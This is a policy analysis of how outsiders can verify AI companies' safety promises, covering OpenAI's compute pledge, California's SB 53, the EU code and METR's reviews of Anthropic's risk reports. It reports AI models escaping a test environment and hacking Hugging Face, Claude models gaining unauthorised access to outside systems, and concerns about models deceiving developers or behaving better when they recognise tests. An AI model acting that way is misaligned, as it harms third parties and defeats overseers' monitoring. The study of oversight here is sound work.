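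Other signatories may have missed the deadline too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published safety policies as of December 2025, including only ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories. Besides Z.ai and Mistral, the list omits IBM, Samsung, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. But METR (2025) had noted in March that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to the Seoul pledges, so the count depends partly on what qualifies as a safety policy.

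The missed deadline made little difference to the grades. Z.ai received a D- for safety frameworks, the same as Alibaba Cloud, which had never promised to publish one. Mistral received an F, the same as DeepSeek, which, like Alibaba Cloud, had not signed. The grades are reasonable for an index of safety practices, since none of the four companies has published a framework. But a reader who wants to know which companies keep their promises would also have to look up who had signed.

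### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, the same month as the first White House pledges, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise has a percentage, a baseline and an end date, which make it look much more precise than most of the White House commitments, but outsiders did not know how much computing power OpenAI had secured and could not see who was using it.

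Outside observers could see OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team, the team's research papers and, in May 2024, the departure of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The rest came from people who knew the team's work. About six of them told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never used this power and was changing the agreements.

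According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get the promised computing power as 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, the team could have received very little after ten months and still been on track. But that schedule is hard to reconcile with OpenAI disbanding the team, unless the company meant to give the computing power to someone else.

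OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions, but it later addressed the pledge in a reply to US senators. In a 2024 letter, available from the Senate, they had asked what OpenAI was doing to honour the pledge and, if it did not plan to honour it, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research. OpenAI replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still upholding it. Altman wrote the same in an August 2024 post quoted by NDTV.

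OpenAI has a point about the team. In its 2023 announcement, it dedicated the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI and expected several teams to contribute. But Altman's phrase, "safety efforts across the entire company", is much broader and might include stopping a current chatbot from giving offensive answers. The other terms became looser too. OpenAI's letter replaced "four years" with "a multi-year period", and Altman's post left out "secured to date". Neither the letter nor the post explained how OpenAI was counting the computing power.

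The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as originally worded. This would probably be easy, since 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 must be a small fraction of what it has now. To confirm that OpenAI had kept the promise, an outsider would need the July 2023 total, records of how much computing power each project had used since, and a rule for deciding which projects counted.

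A scorecard limited to company documents could not have exposed this problem. Wang and colleagues excluded news reports, so they gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research even though they used evidence from up to seven months after Kahn's article. Excluding news reports treats companies equally, since some attract much more press coverage than others, but it also leaves out whistleblowers' accounts.

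### What a low score means

The main flaw of scorecards is that a company can keep a commitment and still score zero because it publishes no evidence. A company that guards its model weights extremely well but publishes nothing about it would get the same zero for protecting them as one that leaves them where any employee can copy them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be keeping commitments without publishing any evidence, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. The problem matters most for security, where a company has a good reason to keep quiet.

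Scores can also be too high. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful, so a company could score well by describing a safeguard it does not have.

A company's silence about a practice is much stronger evidence that the practice doesn't exist if the company has promised to disclose it. Suppose half of all companies have an insider-threat programme, and a company without one never claims to have it. If only 20% of the companies with a programme mention it publicly, a silent company has a 44% chance of having one. If all companies have promised to disclose their programmes and 90% of those with one do, the chance falls to 9%.

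If a company promises to publish a document, failing to publish it can itself be a breach. The White House commitments required companies to publish safety evaluations of their new models, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for doing so. The other 11 may not be in breach, because the commitment covered only models above a certain level of capability, while the researchers scored each company's flagship model. A small developer could fairly say that it had never released a model that powerful.

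Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more specific and require companies to report what they did about each one, for example within six months. A company that ignored a commitment would then be as easy to identify as Z.ai and Mistral were. Companies could still keep the details of their security private. Anthropic got the point for detecting insider threats by disclosing that it had a programme, and that disclosure is unlikely to help anyone trying to steal its models.

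## California and EU laws: making developers publish and keep to their plans

Z.ai and Mistral faced no penalty for missing the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Since January 2026, California has been able to sue a large AI developer that doesn't publish a safety framework or doesn't follow the one it published. The law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

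### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a *frontier model*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). To be a *large frontier developer*, a company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

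Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't cover a broken promise not to train on customers' files.

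A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and its own use of its models, and comply with it
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses
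- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework

The last rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish a simpler report, disclose incidents and avoid false statements about risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

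SB 53 goes further than the FTC's rule against deception. A developer violates the law by failing to comply with its own framework, and the state doesn't have to show that the broken promise would have mattered to a consumer. If a company wrote a three-month testing deadline into its framework, as Anthropic did in its early scaling policy, finishing three days late could be a violation.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. They must describe their approach to each of the ten subjects, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details, though it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

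### The outside audit that lawmakers dropped

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety plans. Lawmakers removed this requirement before they passed the bill. The California Legislature's analysis of the September amendments lists safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but no audit. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

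Companies must still disclose their use of outside evaluators. A framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them, and each model report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by saying it used none, much as it could under the Seoul pledges.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify their claims. The law's text supports the first part of that description more clearly than the second. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or run its own tests.

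The Assure Act, a California bill announced in December 2026, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### Reading OpenAI's framework against its own model report

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared two published documents, the model's report and OpenAI's safety framework (the Preparedness Framework). It alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not applying the safeguards against a misaligned model that the framework required at that level.

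OpenAI denied this. It said those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals by itself over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not appear to have this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

A reader could confirm the capability level, the text of the framework and that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards. This is much more than the public could learn from Google's redacted privacy assessments. But a reader could not confirm that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because that claim depended on OpenAI's own tests and judgement. A reader also could not settle what the framework meant. A court might have to do that, although OpenAI wrote the text and could have made it clear. The attorney general appears not to have brought a case over this or any other alleged violation of SB 53 by early December.

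### A hack below the reporting threshold

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts days later, and none of these events triggered SB 53. California said that OpenAI's incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

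The threshold is very high. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

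Only the fourth could plausibly have applied to a break-in that injured nobody, but a model can escape a test environment through a software flaw without deceiving anyone.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The extension would have covered the Hugging Face hack. It would help less with incidents that a developer misses or conceals, because developers would still report on themselves.

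The public will learn little about the individual cases that companies report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

### Who can safely report a violation

Employees are the most likely source of evidence about a concealed incident. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a *covered employee* who reports a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. This protection applies even if the employee has signed a confidentiality agreement. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. In court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have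 taken the same action anyway.

However, only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered employees. An engineer who happened to find falsified test results might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow definition to late amendments. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 confirms that they can use that law to report violations.

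SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, so it would not have protected the people who told Fortune that OpenAI's safety team never received the computing power it was promised.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53 after amendments negotiated by the governor. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois has since passed its own law. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes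 faster than detailed rules can.

### The EU's code and its outside evaluators

The EU gives its regulator far more power to investigate developers directly than California does. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

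The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework and sends it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, along with a report on each model. It must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer looked for suitable evaluators early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. The developer still chooses the evaluators, but unlike in California,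 it can't simply decide not to use any.

The public sees less than the regulator does, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office the kind of framework it promised in Seoul without outsiders being able to tell.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, and the Commission appears not to have fined a general-purpose AI developer since.

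### Public summaries of training data

The EU and California also require developers to describe their training data, which is closer to the promises customers care about. California's law, AB 2013, has no computing threshold. It applies to generative AI released since January 2022 and made available to Californians, according to CalMatters' digest of SB 53.

| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
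|---|---|---|
| Sources | The top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, and the names of large public datasets | A high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text | General ranges |
| People's data | Whether the developer trained on users' conversations with its models or data from its other services | Whether the datasets include personal information |
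| Penalty | The Commission's fines | None of its own |

The EU's question about conversations is the most useful of these for checking a promise not to train on customers' data. If a developer had promised never to train on any conversations, a "yes" would show that it had broken that promise. But Anthropic trains on some consumers' chats, so it would have to answer "yes" even if it kept its promise to business customers. A law firm therefore couldn't learn from the answer whether its own files had been used for training.

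A publisher can check whether its website is on the list of domains, but a website that isn't listed may still have been scraped. A developer that scraped 10 million domains could leave 9 million of them off the list.

Outsiders can check the EU summary for Apertus more thoroughly than most. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released this open model in September 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data alongside the summary. A reader can confirm that the listed datasets exist and search them for a particular text. To confirm that the developers used nothing else, a reader would have to rerun parts of the training, as in the protocol of Choi and colleagues. For a commercial model with secret data, a reader could confirm only that the summary exists and answers each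 question.

xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, days before it took effect. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. The vagueness complaint has some force, since "high-level summary" could mean a paragraph or a long list, but it also means that a company can comply while revealing very little.

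### Models below 10²⁶ operations

A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on how many operations it used to train a model, which the public can't see. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026) writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure includes training after the initial run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

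SB 53 also counts that later training. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. If the developer later trains the model with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the updated version is a frontier model. The text is less clear about a small model trained on a larger one's outputs. It doesn't mention the operations used to train the larger model or to produce those outputs, so a developer could argue that neither counts.

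Falling below the line with most of its models does not release a company from the law. One larger model is enough to make it a frontier developer, even if it never sells that model, and so is starting to train one with the intention of crossing the line. A commenter replying to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If even one did, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, but many of its duties apply only to the models above the line:

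| SB 53 rule | Does it apply to a smaller model from a large frontier developer? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Not required, though the company could choose to include the model |
| Publish a report with each new model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, only encouraged |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Make no false statements | Mostly not, because the law defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models |
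| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, because this part of the law covers all of the developer's general-purpose models |

If a framework includes smaller models, the state could argue that breaking its terms for one of them is a violation. Anthropic also publishes detailed reports on its models by choice, so readers may notice no difference between models above and below SB 53's compute threshold, but the company could stop publishing reports for those below it. A company that never crosses the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models or high its revenue. The EU's lower threshold would cover any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as having systemic risk.

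Outsiders have been poor at estimating how much computation goes into training a model. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. The commenter earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times California's threshold, but now thinks several of them fell below the threshold. In November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, estimated that leading models were trained with around 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

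SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report how many operations it used to train a model. California's attorney general could demand the records in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. The EU's AI Office can get the number more easily because the AI Act requires developers to document the computing used in training and to notify the Commission when a model reaches the EU threshold. A verifier with a full training transcript could also calculate the number.

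Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes another route. The company says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and let them monitor measurements such as how it allocates computing power. The evaluators could probably confirm the total for each model if Anthropic let them see the training records.

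By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, taking into account whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers. Revenue is easier to verify than training operations, but it is a poor indicator of what a model can do. Kaplan favours assessing finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Those criteria would reflect the danger more closely, but a company might not know whether the law covered a model until it had trained and tested it.

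### Federal efforts to override the state laws

Congress could replace state laws like California's with a federal standard. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. It would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

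A draft from Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking models would be a much greater power than any in SB 53. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

In December 2025, President Trump also tried to act without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force, though it says that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

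## METR's reviews of Anthropic: outside experts with access to confidential evidence

California's attorney general can read a large developer's safety framework and model reports, but would have to open an investigation to see the records behind them. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to many such records.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, its own argument about how much danger its current models pose. The report runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic used it to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR reviewed the parts of the report on misalignment and on AI that automates research and development (R&D). It also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic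 was improving its models.

### What METR saw and who could change the text

The terms varied considerably from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests of METR's own | Could edit the draft, though METR approved the final version |
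| Review of the misalignment section (October 20) | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Could veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of R&D speed and review of the R&D section (November 5) | Eleven weeks with internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything that was not public, and did |

METR (2026) disclosed in its summary that the September work was unpaid. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also took no payment for the speed assessment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

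On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

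METR had already shown that it would criticise a report while accepting its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the models covered in Anthropic's February risk report were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. But it found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion on its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. PwC's favourable reports on Facebook had given only a single overall opinion, so a reader could not have learned from them that the conclusion was probably right but the evidence was poor.

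### The misalignment review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that severe misalignment Anthropic does not know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes and behave better when they do.

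*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

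That makes the favourable verdict temporary. A model that can't carry out complicated sabotage is fairly safe whatever its aims, but its successor may be able to. If the safeguards had convinced METR, its conclusion would have been more likely to hold for the next model.

METR's review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR could assess the company's argument but had no independent view of the systems. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made minor edits but did not change its conclusions.

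Preparing for METR's work also led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July, the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had overlooked. These contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR did not discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might not have looked at those transcripts if it had not been gathering material for an outsider.

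### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The November 5 assessment took far more work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and data on how employees used AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models themselves. They therefore relied on Anthropic's records of how those models performed.

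Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

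The lowest of these estimates would mean almost no acceleration. The team also relied on other evidence, most of which the public can't see. The benchmarks could either overstate or understate the acceleration. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. But its models are also close to the maximum score on more and more tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

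METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. On a simple reading of METR's guess, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI would have added another 0.8 times the earlier pace.

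Employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls on Slack, an office messaging service, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is not as far from a doubling as it sounds, though, according to a calculation by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the reasoning runs as follows:

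1. Capabilities improve through better methods and through more training compute. If AI doubles overall progress by speeding up only the methods, better methods have to arrive roughly two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work gets faster, the work has to speed up by the square of the desired gain, so by four to nine times.
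3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

The numbers 10 and 12 are close, but this is only weak support, because Cotra had to guess several inputs and the polls measured how fast people felt they were working.

### The August report's "factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had the private version and could compare the two texts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

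METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it judged that the report had understated the acceleration. The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's central estimate. But Anthropic's policy set a warning threshold at two, so readers had good reason to want to know how close the company was to it.

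METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". A reviewer with only the public report could not have made that criticism as confidently.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. In a post on X that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's work but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

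### What redaction cost the public

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had negotiated the right to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

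Readers can therefore see that METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, but not why. Outsiders have argued about the benchmark index, but it was only part of METR's case. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more "than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger reason than the ones companies gave for redacting privacy assessments. A detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors, and people worried about the pace of AI don't want it to spread. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such details secret, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary.

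The redactions in the August risk report created a different problem because they were likely to make readers too optimistic. The public version omits some examples in the internal one that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Had the withheld evidence pointed both ways, readers would only have been less certain. Without METR, they would not have known that the omissions favoured Anthropic. Anthropic may have had security reasons for leaving out these examples, but a general warning that the full record was less favourable would have revealed little.

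In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published six weeks before the speed assessment, Cotra (2026) argues for disclosure partly because outsiders who see only a verdict can't tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, and a company could choose the second kind. Cotra also thinks that developers' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. The speed assessment did this and produced a good deal of evidence, but most of the best evidence went unpublished.

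Congress could get the full report by subpoenaing Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urged lawmakers to do so, though he accepted the redactions as a condition of having the report at all. The FTC could read the unredacted assessments of Google and Facebook without a subpoena, because its orders entitled it to them.

### The promise to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and no longer promised to pause on its own. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

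The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could just as well have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. Critics including Mowshowitz objected to the loss of firm commitments, while GovAI's researchers preferred candour about the company's constraints.

METR's reviews could not have prevented the change, because a reviewer can only check whether Anthropic kept its promise, and Anthropic changed the promise itself. If METR had examined compliance in January, it might have found that Anthropic had never been required to pause. In March, METR would have had no such requirement to check. METR's October finding still suggests why the old promise would have mattered. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were limited, and the old promise covered what would happen once the models were more capable and the safeguards had not caught up.

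Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both later reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents. Anthropic did so without being bound to, which counts in its favour. But without a stated condition for slowing down, an outsider can't identify an occasion when the company should have slowed down and didn't.

The company also changed other parts of the policy between its February and August risk reports, including the threshold for automated R&D and the rules on redaction and outside review. An evaluator can at least keep the old wording, judge the company against both versions, and point out when a change came just before a limit would have applied.

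### A threshold declared in a securities filing

Cotra summarises Anthropic's current threshold for automated R&D as having two conditions. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that its models are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause.

In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. An S-1 is the registration document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. METR's assessment followed on November 5, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than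 on what it had observed from current models.

METR had estimated that the doubling was already happening. The two positions can both be true, because METR compared recent progress with the average since March 2024, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, METR's factor of 2 would be about 1.7 under the policy. METR also measured only well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't resolve the question without the redacted data.

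A statement in an S-1 carries more legal risk than one in a risk report. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the S-1 contained a false or misleading statement of material fact when it took effect. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen, and a deliberate falsehood can be a crime.

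Anthropic's statement is largely an opinion about the future, so it is harder to challenge in court. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, an investor would generally have to show that Anthropic did not believe the statement, that it contained a false fact, or that it was misleading because Anthropic left out something about its basis. The law protects many companies' forecasts from lawsuits if they include proper warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

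The materiality test is also more useful here than the FTC's, because an investor might care how fast a developer's research is going even if its customers don't. But Section 11 protects only investors, and only against false descriptions. If Anthropic accurately reported that it had met the threshold and then did nothing, neither shareholders nor anyone harmed by a model would have a claim under Section 11.

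### The five questions

METR controls its own methods and conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the seven criteria Google selected for itself. But when it reviews the risk report, it has to start from thresholds that Anthropic wrote and can change.

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine, and METR's refusal of payment removes the most obvious pressure, though not all of it. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, and one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

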